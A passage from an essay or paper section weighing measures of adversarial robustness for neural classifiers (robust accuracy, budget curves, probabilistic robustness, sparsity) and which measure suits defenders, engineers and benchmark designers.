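The difference between B and C could matter in practice, because a filter that removed one direction from every input would secure B but still leave C with nine boundaries within reach.

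### Who needs which measure?

A defender who faces a deliberate attacker needs to know whether that attacker can succeed. The first measure to use is robust accuracy at the attacker's likely budget, tested with attacks built for the particular defence and, if the network is small enough, supplemented by a certificate. If the budget is uncertain, a curve of robust accuracy against budget covers all the possibilities. Probabilistic robustness is close to useless for this purpose, as the results of CVaR training show.

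An engineer worried about chance noise should measure the failure rate on random draws from a realistic noise distribution, rather than an attack's success rate. Random draws measure the risk directly, and they are practical unless the acceptable failure rate is tiny. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 draws without a failure. Errors on clean inputs should count as failures, since they affect the user whether or not noise caused them. If the acceptable failure rate is below about one in a million, the engineer needs a rare-event method. Rossolini's directional perturbation risk, which biases the noise towards an attack, is an option if the real disturbances might lean in a harmful direction.

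Researchers comparing defences have the best reason to measure coverage, but they should draw the curve first because it separates A from B. Sparsity is worth adding where it gives a different result from boundary distance, as it seems to in Olivier and Raj's l-infinity results.

### Should robust accuracy remain the main benchmark?

There is a good case for treating robust accuracy as essential. Olivier and Raj do so, and they offer sparsity as an addition to it.

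An attacker who can search freely needs only one perturbation that works, so a defence that removes most, but not all, of the working perturbations deserves little credit. Robustness to the worst perturbation within a given budget also implies robustness to noise within that budget, but the reverse isn't true.

Anyone can check a claim that a defence fails by running the network once on the adversarial example, but checking a sparsity of 0.55 requires repeating the whole measurement with a stronger attack. Hypervolume rises with overconfidence, and scores for probabilistic robustness depend on which images are counted. A developer could therefore get a flattering number more easily from any of these measures than from a standard attack at a standard budget, although gradient masking can inflate robust accuracy too.

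The main objection to robust accuracy, that it gives the same score to models as different as A and B, applies to testing at a single budget rather than to testing the worst case. The curve of robust accuracy against budget includes the usual score as one of its points, and the same kind of checkable evidence supports every point. A public benchmark could report the whole curve and mark the usual budget on it, so readers would still have the number they use now.
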